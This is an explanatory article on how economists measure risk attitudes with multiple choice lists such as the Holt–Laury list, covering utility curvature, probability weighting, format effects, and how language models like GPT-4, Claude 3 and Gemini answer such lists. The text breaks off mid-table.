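# Measuring language models' risk attitudes with multiple choice lists

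## How a choice list turns answers into a measure of risk attitude

A multiple choice list, or choice list, is a questionnaire that economists use to measure a person's attitude to risk. Each row offers two options, usually gambles for money, and one of them becomes steadily more attractive from row to row. Most people start by choosing one option and switch to the other further down the list. Economists infer a person's risk attitude from the row where they switch, called the switching row.

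Since 2024, researchers have given such lists, as text, to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly because people have begun to let these systems act for them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who agree on how much better one restaurant is than another, and on the odds of getting a table at the better one. One tries for the better restaurant and the other books the mediocre one, because they give different weight to a possible failure. An AI assistant that makes the booking will also tend toward one choice or the other, and a choice list is meant to express that tendency as a number. What the number means is easiest to explain with people first.

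### The ten rows

The best-known list comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Each row offers a choice between a safe option, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The safe option is called safe only because its two payoffs are closer together. The payoffs are the same in every row, but the chance of getting the higher one rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Within each row, that chance is the same for both options.

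Participants saw only the two options. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) calculated the values in the other columns below for each row in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?* The last column, σ, is discussed shortly.

| Row | Safe option | Risky option | Expected value, safe | Expected value, risky | σ of someone who switches here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% $2.00, 90% $1.60 | 10% $3.85, 90% $0.10 | $1.640 | $0.475 | below −1.71 |
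| 2 | 20% $2.00, 80% $1.60 | 20% $3.85, 80% $0.10 | $1.680 | $0.850 | −1.71 to −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% $2.00, 70% $1.60 | 30% $3.85, 70% $0.10 | $1.720 | $1.225 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% $2.00, 60% $1.60 | 40% $3.85, 60% $0.10 | $1.760 | $1.600 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% $2.00, 50% $1.60 | 50% $3.85, 50% $0.10 | $1.800 | $1.975 | −0.15 to 0.14 |
| 6 | 60% $2.00, 40% $1.60 | 60% $3.85, 40% $0.10 | $1.840 | $2.350 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
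| 7 | 70% $2.00, 30% $1.60 | 70% $3.85, 30% $0.10 | $1.880 | $2.725 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% $2.00, 20% $1.60 | 80% $3.85, 20% $0.10 | $1.920 | $3.100 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% $2.00, 10% $1.60 | 90% $3.85, 10% $0.10 | $1.960 | $3.475 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% $2.00 | 100% $3.85 | $2.000 | $3.850 | above 1.37 |

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Rows 4 and 5 are where the balance tips:

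Row 4, safe: 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76
Row 4, risky: 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60

Row 5, safe: 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80
Row 5, risky: 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.975

A risk-neutral person, who chooses by expected value alone, takes the safe option in the first four rows and the risky option from row 5 on. A risk-averse person accepts a lower expected value to reduce the spread in payoffs, and so stays with the safe option longer. Choosing the safe option through row 6, for instance, costs about 18 cents of expected value in row 5 and another 51 cents in row 6. A risk-seeking person switches to the risky option before row 5.

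Holt and Laury first ran the list, for real money, with 175 people at three American universities, most of them students. Averaged over two rounds, 66% of the completed lists were risk-averse, 26% risk-neutral and 8% risk-seeking. Most of the risk aversion was moderate, with 26% of the lists containing five safe choices, 23% six, 13% seven and only 4% eight or more.

### From a switching row to a number

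Counting safe choices is enough to rank people who filled in the same list. To compare answers across lists with different payoffs, economists convert the switching row into a parameter of a utility function, a formula for how much a sum of money is worth to the chooser. The usual one is

u(x) = x^(1−σ)

where x is the payoff and σ is the curvature (Holt and Laury call it r). At σ = 0 the function is a straight line, every dollar counts the same, and the chooser is risk-neutral. Above zero the curve flattens as x grows, so an extra dollar adds less to someone who already has several, and the chooser is risk-averse. Below zero it steepens, and the chooser seeks risk. (At σ = 1 economists put the logarithm of x in place of the power, and above 1 they divide by 1−σ so that more money still means more utility.)

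The chooser now compares expected utilities instead of expected values. Take σ = 0.5, which makes u(x) the square root of x. In row 6, the safe option has an expected utility of 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.354 and the risky option 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.304, so the chooser takes the safe option. In row 7, the expected utilities are 1.369 for the safe option and 1.468 for the risky one, so the chooser switches to the risky option after six safe choices.

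Plenty of other values of σ lead to the same ten answers. The lower limit is the σ at which the chooser would be indifferent in row 6:

0.6 × 2.00^(1−σ) + 0.4 × 1.60^(1−σ) = 0.6 × 3.85^(1−σ) + 0.4 × 0.10^(1−σ)

The numerical solution is about 0.41. With a smaller σ, the risky option would already be preferred in row 6. The same equation with row 7's probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, gives about 0.68. With a larger σ, the safe option would still be preferred in row 7. A switch at row 7 therefore places σ between about 0.41 and 0.68, and the answers don't narrow that range further.

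So one completed list yields an interval, and at the two ends the interval has no outer limit. Holzmeister and Stefan, in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, accordingly count two tasks as giving the same result when their intervals overlap. A single figure for σ requires many answers and an assumption about error. Holt and Laury assumed that people choose the safe option with probability

U_safe^(1/μ) / (U_safe^(1/μ) + U_risky^(1/μ))

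where each U is an expected utility and μ measures noise. When μ is close to zero the better option almost always wins; when μ is large the choice approaches a coin toss. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 the formula follows the average low-stakes answers closely.

That σ applies only to the stakes at which it was measured, though. Multiplying every payoff by 20 multiplies every term in the comparison by 20^(1−σ). This factor cancels out, so the formula predicts the same switching row. But when Holt and Laury paid twenty times as much, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0, and it reached 7.2 among the 18 people who played for ninety times as much.

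Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, object to the conversion itself because the function x^(1−σ) bends in only one direction. Someone who sees little difference between $1.60 and $2.00, and cares mainly about the best and worst payoffs, has a utility curve that is flat in the middle and steep at both ends, which is compatible with any number of safe choices. Goeree and García-Pola gave 72 people a version of the list with payoffs about ten times as large, followed by pairs of gambles with the same expected value but different spreads. A person whose utility curve flattens throughout should always reject the wider spread. On the list, 69.4% of participants made five or more safe choices. In the paired gambles, only 29.6% of answers fitted a flattening curve, and the number of safe choices on the list did not predict who gave those answers.

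Healy (2020) is less concerned, writing in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* that the switching row is still a meaningful measure of risk tolerance even if the formula is wrong. Both views can be right. A person who takes the safe option in row 6 gives up 51 cents of expected value whatever the shape of their utility curve, but a wrong formula becomes a problem when someone applies the σ from that list to gambles with other payoffs.

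### Checks on the answers, and a reason to be honest

In row 10, the safe option pays $2.00 for certain and the risky option pays $3.85 for certain, so anyone who has understood the question and wants money should choose the risky option, however risk-averse they are. This makes the row a comprehension check. It also catches one kind of corner answer, in which a person chooses the same option in every row. Someone who makes ten safe choices fails the check, but ten risky choices pass it and could come from either an extreme taste for risk or ticking one column without reading.

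How many people fail depends a good deal on the instructions. In *Complexity in risk elicitation may affect the conclusions* (2018), Charness, Eckel and colleagues gave the list to 111 people in San Diego with Holt and Laury's original written instructions, and 22% took the $2.00. In Texas, where the experimenters used longer instructions and read them aloud, none of 134 people did.

A second warning sign is multiple switching, where someone moves to the risky option and then back again. No fixed σ can produce that pattern, since the risky option only gets better further down the list. In Holt and Laury's first low-stakes round, 28 of 212 people did it. Holt and Laury kept them in and counted their safe choices, because most of the stray answers lay close to a clear dividing point. Charness and colleagues put the usual rate at about 10% among university students and well over 50% in some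 studies of villagers in developing countries. Some multiple switching comes from misunderstanding. Bruner (2008) cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.3% in one format, and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another, by stressing how the payment rule worked. Chew, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference*, instead treat it as a sign that choice is partly random, and found that people with more irregular patterns also chose plainly inferior options more often.

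Experimenters can prevent multiple switches by asking only for the row at which the person wants to switch, a variant that Conte et al. (2026) call the switching multiple price list. But this also removes a sign of confusion, because a confused person now gives a single switching row that looks like everyone else's.

Experimenters pay for only one of the ten rows because a person who expected to be paid for all ten could let a cautious choice in one row offset a bold one in another. They roll a ten-sided die to pick the row, then roll again to play out the option the person chose there.

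Healy explains why choosing one row at random to count rewards honest answers. Suppose a die roll selects one of six rows, and someone lies on the third. The lie changes nothing unless the die shows three, in which case the person receives the option they like less, so lying can only hurt them. This argument assumes that people weigh each row on its own. Brown and Healy found in *Separated Decisions* that it can fail when all the rows appear together in one list.

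### One gamble against rising sure amounts

Another type of list compares one fixed gamble with a sure payment that grows from row to row. Holzmeister and Stefan used a gamble that pays €15 or €5 with equal chances, against nine sure amounts from €5 to €15 in steps of €1.25. Here the person starts by choosing the gamble and later switches to the sure payment. The certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values exactly as much as the gamble, lies between the sure amounts just before and just after the switch.

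If someone prefers the gamble to €7.50 but prefers €8.75 to the gamble, their certainty equivalent lies between those two amounts. The gamble has an expected value of €10, so this person would give up between €1.25 and €2.50 in expected value to avoid the uncertainty, which makes them risk-averse. A certainty equivalent above €10 would indicate risk-seeking. With the same utility function as before, this range corresponds to a σ between roughly 0.93 and 2, a much wider interval than a switch at row 7 of the Holt–Laury list implies.

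The first and last rows of this kind of list serve as comprehension checks. The gamble always pays between €5 and €15, so it makes no sense to take a sure €5 in the first row or refuse a sure €15 in the last. The format is also easy to adapt to other goods. In Healy's example, a person chooses between a cheeseburger and every sum from $0.01 to $20.00, and the row where they switch gives their price for a cheeseburger.

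### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Curvature concerns how people value the payoffs. They may also distort the probabilities, and economists describe this with a weighting function, often

w(p) = p^α / (p^α + (1−p)^α)^(1/α)

At α = 1, a stated probability counts at face value. Below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. With α = 0.6, a 10% chance carries a weight of about 19% and a 90% chance about 70%. Drichoutis and Lusk, who write γ for α, cite estimates for people between 0.56 and 0.71. They also show how this weighting affects the Holt–Laury list. If a person has linear utility and an α of 0.6, the even chance in row 5 carries a weight of only about 42%. The risky option in that row is then less attractive than the safe one, so the person switches at row 6 and would be classed as slightly risk-averse from the σ in the table. The switching row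 alone cannot separate probability weighting from curvature. Drichoutis and Lusk argue that this list contains more information about probability weighting than about curvature, since it uses ten different probabilities and only four sums of money. Their remedy is a companion list that fixes every probability at one half and varies the payoffs.

Loss aversion (λ) is the weight a person gives a loss relative to a gain of the same size. With λ = 2, losing $10 hurts twice as much as winning $10 pleases. Such a person would decline a coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10. The expected value is a gain of $2.50, but the person values the toss at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −2.5. Estimating λ requires rows with negative payoffs, which neither the Holt–Laury list nor the certainty-equivalent list above has.

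### When a language model fills in the list

A language model receives its question as a prompt, the whole text that it has to continue. It processes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of a long one. For each next token, the model computes an option score, also called a logit, for every candidate in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends by asking for "A" or "B", only the scores for those two letters matter.

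To turn scores into an answer, the software divides each score by a setting called temperature, converts the results into probabilities and draws a token at random. If "A" is the safe option, scores one point higher than "B", and no other token has a real chance, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer is always "A". This is the same arithmetic as in Holt and Laury's formula for noisy choice, with temperature in place of μ and the scores in place of the logarithms of expected utility. However, the experimenter sets the temperature, whereas μ has to be estimated for people.

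Researchers often give a model the same prompt dozens or hundreds of times, which is called repeated sampling. At a temperature of 1, the share of safe answers approximates the probability that the model assigns to the safe option. At a temperature of 0, the answers are nearly identical, so repeating the prompt adds almost no information. If the provider discloses the option scores, researchers can get the probabilities directly from them.

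Many recent models also generate reasoning before they answer. The final "A" or "B" then depends on both the question and that reasoning, which may include the calculated expected values. The scores for the two letters at the end mostly reflect the reasoning's conclusion, so a researcher has to sample the reasoning too in order to sample the model's behaviour.

Some of what makes the list work with people, most obviously payment, has no counterpart in a prompt. A researcher can write that one row will be drawn and paid, but no money changes hands, so the argument that payment encourages honest answers does not apply. With people, payment matters most at high stakes. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by ninety and paid them, people made 7.2 safe choices on average, compared with 5.3 when the same payoffs were imaginary. Of the 93 people who faced both real and imaginary payoffs at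 twenty times the base level, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. It is therefore fairer to compare a model's choices with those people made without pay.

Holt and Laury noticed that people often filled in the easy rows at the top and bottom first, and crossed out and changed answers near the switching row. A model that has to give ten answers in one reply writes them in order, and each answer becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. Unless the model drafts its reply beforehand, it cannot go back and correct row 4 after reaching row 7.

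Finally, treating the switching row as a measure of risk attitude assumes that the answers come from a subject who persists over time. After the high-stakes rounds, Holt and Laury gave people the original low-stakes list again. Almost half of those who had played for high real stakes made exactly as many safe choices as they had the first time, and very few changed by more than one. That stability is some evidence that the switching row reflects something about the person. A model that a researcher queries afresh each time has no memory of its previous answer. A hundred replies are draws from one model under one prompt, and they vary because of the temperature setting and the reasoning text. If 66 of them are risk-averse, the percentage matches the one Holt and Laury found, but theirs was the share of different people who were risk-averse.

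## What the list format does to people's answers

If a switching row measures something about a person, it should stay the same when an experimenter changes the list but not the gambles. Economists have tested this by removing rows, reversing their order, showing them one at a time, and asking about a single row on its own. People's answers changed in most of these experiments. The size of these changes matters when comparing a language model with people, because the people gave their answers in one particular format.

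### Leaving rows out

A person who compares expected utilities looks only at the two gambles in the row. The calculation for row 6 is the same whether the list ends at row 7 or at row 10. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, tested this with 145 students in Barcelona, using the Holt–Laury list with its payoffs tripled and in euros. The students filled in the full list and several seven-row versions of it. Rows 4 to 7 appeared in every version, which makes the answers there directly comparable. These are the shares of students who chose the safe option:

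| List | Row 4 | Row 5 | Row 6 | Row 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rows | 97% | 89% | 71% | 34% |
| Without rows 1–3 | 99% | 91% | 76% | 36% |
| Without rows 8–10 | 97% | 80% | 58% | 18% |

When Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre cut the last three rows, where the chances of winning are best, students chose the risky option more often. Over rows 1 to 7, the average number of safe choices fell from about 5.9 to about 5.5. A comparison of each student's answers on the two lists found a significant drop in safe choices in rows 6 and 7 (p = 0.007 and p = 0.001). On both lists, most students still chose the safe option in row 6 and the risky option in row 7. Cutting the first three rows had no significant effect.

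When Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre printed the rows in reverse, with the best ones first, cutting those rows again reduced the share of safe choices, from 67% to 49% in row 6 and from 31% to 16% in row 7. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people paying special attention to the end of a list. They prefer an explanation based on the economist Mark Machina's proposal that people become more cautious when the prospects in front of them improve. They reject the idea that people switch in the middle, because the share of safe choices in the middle row of a seven-row list ranged from 36% to 97%.

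That rules out only a crude version of the idea. A slight pull toward the middle would make people switch earlier when the bottom rows are removed and later when the top rows are removed. The table shows both shifts, although the second is too small to distinguish from chance. Reversing the list doesn't help settle the question, because the middle row stays the same.

Other evidence does suggest that people are drawn to the middle of the list. In *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) left out rows of the Holt–Laury list so that a risk-neutral person would switch at a different point. This changed average measured risk aversion, which Charness and colleagues interpret as a sign that some people switch near the middle whatever the gambles are. They mention a second experiment, with different gambles, that had a similar result. Andersen and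 colleagues concluded that measured risk attitudes depend on the format of the table, but that a researcher who varies the format can correct for this, and that the general finding that people are risk-averse holds up.

*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences Using Field Experiments*, by Harrison, Lau and colleagues, discusses a further variant, the iterative list. After a person switches, a second list divides the gap around the switch into finer steps. A switch at row 7 of the Holt–Laury list leaves σ anywhere between 0.41 and 0.68. A second list that runs from 60% to 70% in steps of one percentage point would narrow this to an interval about 0.03 wide. Any pull toward the middle of the second list can shift the estimate only slightly, because the whole list covers a small range. However, if the person makes a mistake in the first list, the second list divides the wrong interval.

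Experimenters can also make the steps finer from the start. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, gave students in Bari either a ten-row or a twenty-row list with the same payoffs, then had them choose again after 24 practice rounds with real dice. After practice, students' answers moved slightly toward risk on the ten-row list and slightly toward caution on the twenty-row list. Neither change was statistically significant, and only about 40 students completed each list correctly. Students who recorded dice results or payoffs incorrectly during practice were more likely to become more cautious, so some of the movement probably came from difficulty with the task.

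### Rising, falling and shuffled rows

An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the rows or of the two options. *Risk aversion and framing effects* (Lévy-Garboua, Maafi and colleagues, 2011) reports the largest test of row order with the Holt–Laury gambles, using 240 people recruited at universities in Paris and Rennes. Participants saw the ten rows either all together (joint presentation) or one after another (separate presentation). Across the rows, the chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% to 100%, fell from 100% to 10%, or varied in random order. Each person completed three or four versions, some with payoffs ten times as large.

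At the original stakes, people with consistent answers made 5.9 safe choices on average when they saw the rows together in rising order. The average was highest, at 6.5, when the rows were shown separately in falling order. The other four combinations averaged between 5.9 and 6.3. At ten times the stakes, the same two formats had the lowest and highest averages, 6.7 and 7.3.

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also estimated σ, allowing for random errors. Their baseline estimate was 0.49, with the rows shown together in rising order. Showing the rows separately added 0.08, and random order and falling order each added 0.06, while raising the payoffs tenfold added 0.28. The format therefore had a smaller effect than the large change in payoffs, but not a negligible one. The estimate for separate presentation is fairly uncertain, because it is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

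The effect of falling order probably has to do with mistakes. A person who begins at 100% faces an easy first question, €3.85 for certain or €2.00 for certain, and Lévy-Garboua and colleagues suggest that this gives them a firmer starting point than someone who begins at 10%. In their example, a risk-neutral person should make four safe choices but is unsure. The person chooses the safe option in rows 1 and 2, the risky one in row 3, the safe one in row 4 and the risky one in every later row. That makes only three safe choices, so the person seems to like risk. When Lévy-Garboua and colleagues dropped everyone with inconsistent answers, the effect of falling order was no longer significant, but the estimate for separate presentation stayed about the same.

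### One pair, alone or inside a list

When the rows are presented separately, a person still answers all ten and soon notices the pattern. A stricter test is to ask each person only one question. Charness and colleagues gave 731 of their 976 participants in San Diego and Texas a single row each from the Holt–Laury list, and gave the rest the full list.

People who saw the full list were more cautious in the early rows. In row 3, the safe option has an expected value about 50 cents higher. In San Diego, 82% of people chose it when they saw the full list, compared with 66% when they saw the row alone. In Texas the figures were 94% and 78%. By row 7 the difference had vanished in Texas, and in San Diego it was small and reversed.

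The format also changed a conclusion about men and women. When people saw only one row, men were about 20 percentage points less likely than women to choose the safe option, but on the full list there was no significant difference. Most of the change came from the men. In row 3, 91% of men chose the safe option when they saw the full list, compared with 62% when they saw that row alone. For women, the figures were 85% and 80%.

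Charness and colleagues trust the single rows more, because one question is easier to understand than ten. But in Texas, people who saw one row were closer to an even split at both ends of the list than people who saw all ten. Fewer of them took the safe option in row 3, and more took it in row 9 (12% against 4%). Careless answers would produce the same pattern, and there is no way to check for them when each person answers only once.

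In another experiment the list had the opposite effect. For *Eliciting risk preferences using choice lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) recruited 571 people from an online labour market and offered them bonuses of up to $4. One question was a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. Some people got this question by itself, or with one other question on a separate screen. Others saw it as row 11 of a 26-row list in which the chance of winning $4 fell from 100% to 50% in steps of two percentage points. The share who took the gamble was 23% when the question was on its own screen and 45% when it was in the list.

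Freeman and colleagues trace this to the rule that one randomly drawn row determines the payment. Suppose someone would give up a sure $3 for a 90% chance of $4 but not for an 80% chance. If she is asked only about the 80% gamble, she takes the $3. If both questions are in a list and one is drawn for payment, choosing the 90% gamble in its row already gives her a 5% chance of getting nothing, because there is a 50% chance that this row is drawn and a 10% chance that the gamble then fails. Choosing the $3 in the other row therefore no longer guarantees her $3. If she liked the $3 because it was certain, she now has less reason to choose it, and the 80% gamble looks better by comparison.

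If this explanation is right, the list should not change people's answers when neither option is certain, because there is no certainty to take away. Freeman and colleagues tested this by halving all the probabilities, so that people chose between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. This time 30% chose the riskier option when the question was asked alone and 38% chose it in the list, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.17). The result fits the explanation. It also reduces the apparent conflict with Charness and colleagues, since rows 1 to 9 of the Holt–Laury list contain no sure payment.

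There are reasons to doubt this explanation. It relies on people having a special liking for certainty, and the direct evidence for that in the same sample is weak. Among people who answered the questions without a list, the share choosing the riskier option rose only from 23% to 30% when certainty was removed, which was not significant. Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, later varied the payment and the presentation independently in a large sample, and again found more risk-taking when a choice between a safe prize and a gamble was part of a list. The difference remained when they told people in advance which choice would determine their payment. Those people faced no random draw, so at least part of the effect must come from seeing the other rows.

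### When people switch more than once

The rates of multiple switching in the previous section came from individual experiments. Charness and colleagues cite a broader review by Filippin and Crosetto, which covers 54 experiments with the Holt–Laury list and about 7,000 participants. Its categories add up to about 12% of men and 16% of women who switched more than once. A further 1 to 2% switched properly but took the smaller sure payment in row 10.

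These rates depend heavily on how the experimenter runs the task. In Lévy-Garboua and colleagues' low-stakes lists, 31% of people's first attempts were inconsistent, meaning that they switched more than once or took the safe option in every row. By the third attempt, the rate had fallen to 12%. It was 25% for lists in rising order and 14% for lists in falling order. With payoffs ten times as large, 7.5% of lists were inconsistent when people saw all the rows together and 16.7% when they saw them separately, perhaps because people who see all the rows can go back and correct an earlier answer.

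Dropping people who give inconsistent answers may distort the sample, because some groups give them more often than others. In San Diego, 36% of the women and 21% of the men gave answers on the full list that don't fit any fixed attitude to risk, so dropping these people would raise the proportion of men in the sample.

The alternative is to rule out a second switch. In their version of the list, Goeree and García-Pola told people that once they had chosen the risky option, they could not choose the safe one in any later row. Each participant's choices then give exactly one interval for σ, so no one's data has to be discarded.

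But the rule can also turn a small slip into a large measurement error. Take the uncertain risk-neutral person from before, who made two safe choices, one risky choice, another safe choice and then only risky ones. If they can switch freely, a researcher who counts safe choices gets three, which corresponds to a σ between −0.49 and −0.15. If they can switch only once, the risky choice in row 3 commits them to the risky option in every later row. They end with two safe choices and a σ between −0.95 and −0.49, which is further from the true value of zero, and the researcher can't tell from the record that they hesitated. They can still fix the mistake before submitting, but a confused person may not notice it.

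Freeman and colleagues tested a compromise. Some of their participants first answered hypothetical questions one at a time, each closer to the point where they seemed likely to switch. The computer then filled in the list from those answers, and people could change any row before it counted. Of these participants, 96% switched at most once, compared with 85% of those who went straight to the list, even though a warning appeared when that second group went back and forth. The guided version therefore gets most of the benefit of the strict rule while still allowing confused people to switch more than once.

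Even without such a rule, a list nudges people toward consistency, as Bouchouicha, Vieider and Wu point out in *Choice lists and ‘standard patterns’ of risk-taking*. They found systematic differences between people's answers to lists and their answers to the same choices posed as separate pairs. A clean single switch may therefore partly reflect the layout as well as the person's preferences.

### Curvature or distorted probabilities

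Drichoutis and Lusk pointed out that the switching row on the Holt–Laury list reflects both the curvature of the utility function and probability weighting. Changing the layout cannot separate the two, and the resulting error can be large.

Consider someone with linear utility who treats a stated chance p as if it were w(p). The safe option pays at least $1.60, plus another $0.40 if the higher payoff comes up, so it is worth 1.60 + 0.40w to this person. The risky option is worth 0.10 + 3.75w. The risky option wins once w exceeds 1.50/3.35, or about 45%. A person who takes probabilities at face value passes that point in row 5. With the weighting function from the previous section and α = 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

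| Row | Stated chance of the higher payoff | Weight it receives | Value of safe option | Value of risky option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 35% | $1.74 | $1.43 |
| 6 | 60% | 39% | $1.76 | $1.57 |
| 7 | 70% | 44% | $1.77 | $1.74 |
| 8 | 80% | 50% | $1.80 | $1.96 |

This person makes seven safe choices. Estimating σ from the switching row gives a value between 0.68 and 0.97, although the person's actual σ is zero. Only 17% of the lists in Holt and Laury's first low-stakes rounds contained seven or more safe choices.

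The distinction matters when someone uses the result to predict another choice. This person gives a 5% chance a weight of about 16%, so they would pay more than $15 for a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $5. Another person could get the same result on the list, seven safe choices, because of curvature, while weighting probabilities at their stated values. That person would pay less than one cent for the ticket.

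An α of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. Drichoutis and Lusk gave the list to 100 students in Greece and estimated curvature and weighting together. At the original stakes, σ was 0.004 and α was 0.501. With payoffs five times as large, α was 0.45 and σ was slightly negative, though not significantly different from zero. On these estimates, the students' caution on the list came entirely from how they treated probabilities. However, the estimate of σ is not very informative because it rests on only four sums of money.

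Goeree and García-Pola's objection applies even to people who take every probability at face value. Their version of the list has payoffs of $1, $16, $21 and $38.50. Suppose someone assigns these payoffs utilities of 0, 0.60, 0.62 and 1. In row 6, the safe option is worth 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.612 and the risky option 0.6, so this person plays safe. In row 7, the values are 0.614 and 0.7, so the person switches. Six safe choices count as risk-averse. Yet the same person would trade a sure $21 for a gamble with a 7/9 chance of $16 and a 2/9 chance of $38.50, because the gamble's utility is 0.69 instead of 0.62. A risk-averse person would refuse the trade, because the gamble's expected value is also $21.

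Goeree and García-Pola's gambles with equal expected values can show whether people like this exist. One gamble offered a 21% chance of $1, a 16% chance of $16 and a 63% chance of $21. The first alternative split the 16% chance of $16 between $1 and $21, and the second split the 63% chance of $21 between $16 and $38.50. All three gambles have an expected value of $16.

Across six such sets, the most common pattern, at 36%, was to reject the first alternative and accept the second, as the person in the example would. That was more common than rejecting both, the risk-averse pattern that the number of safe choices had failed to predict. Only two of the 72 people gave the same pattern in all six sets. Under expected utility theory, everyone would, so the experiment is evidence against the theory behind σ as much as against the list.

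### How defenders of the method respond

One response is to vary the sums of money instead of the probabilities. Drichoutis and Lusk's companion list keeps every probability at 50% and uses 22 different sums, so it can reveal much more about the shape of the utility curve. The person still applies some weight to the 50%, but that weight is the same in every row, and the researcher can estimate it as a single number. At low stakes, the students' answers implied neither significant curvature nor a significant distortion of the 50%. At five times the stakes, σ was 0.23 and the 50% chance carried a weight of only 37%.

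Students answered the companion list less consistently, though. At low stakes, they went back from the risky option to the safe one an average of 0.85 times per list, compared with 0.21 times on the Holt–Laury list. The two options have nearly the same expected value in the first few rows of the companion list, which may explain some of the switching back.

Lists with varying payoffs also seem less sensitive to missing rows. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre repeated their experiment with 104 students, using a list in which each row offered a choice between a coin toss for €15 or €5 and a sure amount, which rose from €5 to €15 down the list. Cutting the last three rows changed the share of safe choices from 29% to 37% in row 4 and from 73% to 72% in row 5, and neither change was significant. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre suggest that such methods may be preferable for measuring risk aversion. However,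 Freeman and colleagues found that using a list nearly doubled risk-taking when people chose between a sure amount and a gamble, as they do in this type of list. Even if removing rows doesn't change people's answers, those answers may still differ from what they would choose if asked a single question.

A second response is to use several lists and estimate all the parameters together. Drichoutis and Lusk took α from the Holt–Laury list and σ from the companion list, then used both to predict answers to a third list they had set aside. At low stakes, the combination predicted as many individual choices correctly as the Holt–Laury estimates and more than the companion-list estimates. At high stakes, all three did about equally well. The combination beat both on a finer measure that also gives higher scores for assigning high probabilities to the choices people make. Its advantage was clear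 at high stakes, but at low stakes its advantage over the Holt–Laury estimates was less clear. Combining lists doesn't fully answer Goeree and García-Pola's objection that any formula with only a few parameters can impose the wrong shape on people's utility.

A third response is to use an error model, such as Holt and Laury's formula with its noise term μ, which allows multiple switchers to stay in the data. This helps with random slips, but the effects of format do not behave like random slips. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues fitted two error models, and separate presentation raised σ by about 0.08 in both. Charness and colleagues also estimated noise separately, and still found a large difference between men and women in the single-row answers but not in the full list.

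## Three printed lists given to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini as text

A single list of gains cannot separate the curvature of a person's utility from their weighting of probabilities, and it does not measure attitudes to losses. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, combined three lists to address both problems. In 2005 they gave the lists to 181 people in nine Vietnamese villages to study how attitudes to risk relate to income. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave nearly the same lists as text to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini.

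### Two lists of gains and one with losses

Every row offers a safe option, A, and a risky option, B. The amounts below are in thousands of dong, so 40 was worth about $2.50.

| List | Rows | Safe option (A) | Risky option (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-shot list | 14 | 30% 40, 70% 10 | 10% X, 90% 5, with X rising from 68 to 1,700 |
| Likely-win list | 14 | 90% 40, 10% 30 | 70% X, 30% 5, with X rising from 54 to 130 |
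| Loss list | 7 | From an even chance of winning 25 or losing 4 to an even chance of winning 1 or losing 8 | From an even chance of winning 30 or losing 21 to an even chance of winning 30 or losing 11 |

For each list, participants named the row at which they wanted to switch from A to B. They could also take B from row 1 or never switch, and the instructions included an example of each so that nobody felt obliged to switch. Participants then drew one of 35 numbered balls to pick the row they would play for real money.

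The value function is the one from the Holt–Laury calculations, extended to losses:

v(x) = x^(1−σ) for a gain
v(x) = −λ(−x)^(1−σ) for a loss

(Tanaka and colleagues use σ for the whole exponent, so their figures have to be subtracted from 1 to match the σ used here.) The weighting function is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

This is a different formula from the one that Drichoutis and Lusk used, but α has the same meaning. With α = 0.7, a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 70% chance as about 62%. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise a smaller gain y, is worth

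v(y) + w(p) × (v(x) − v(y))

On the long-shot list, curvature and probability weighting shift the switching row in opposite directions. Curvature makes the person value the huge payoff in option B less, so they switch later. An α below 1 makes them overweight the 10% chance of getting it, so they switch earlier. Someone who switches at row 7 could therefore be risk-neutral and not distort probabilities, or could have strong curvature and greatly overweight small chances.

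On the likely-win list, they pull in the same direction. Option B now has a 70% chance of its higher payoff, and a person with an α below 1 treats that as less than 70%. The 90% in option A shrinks too, but this matters little because A pays at least 30 anyway. Both a lower α and a higher σ now delay the switch. Tanaka and colleagues tabulated which combinations fit each switching row. These are the ones that fit a switch at row 7:

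| σ | α that fits row 7 of the long-shot list | α that fits row 7 of the likely-win list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
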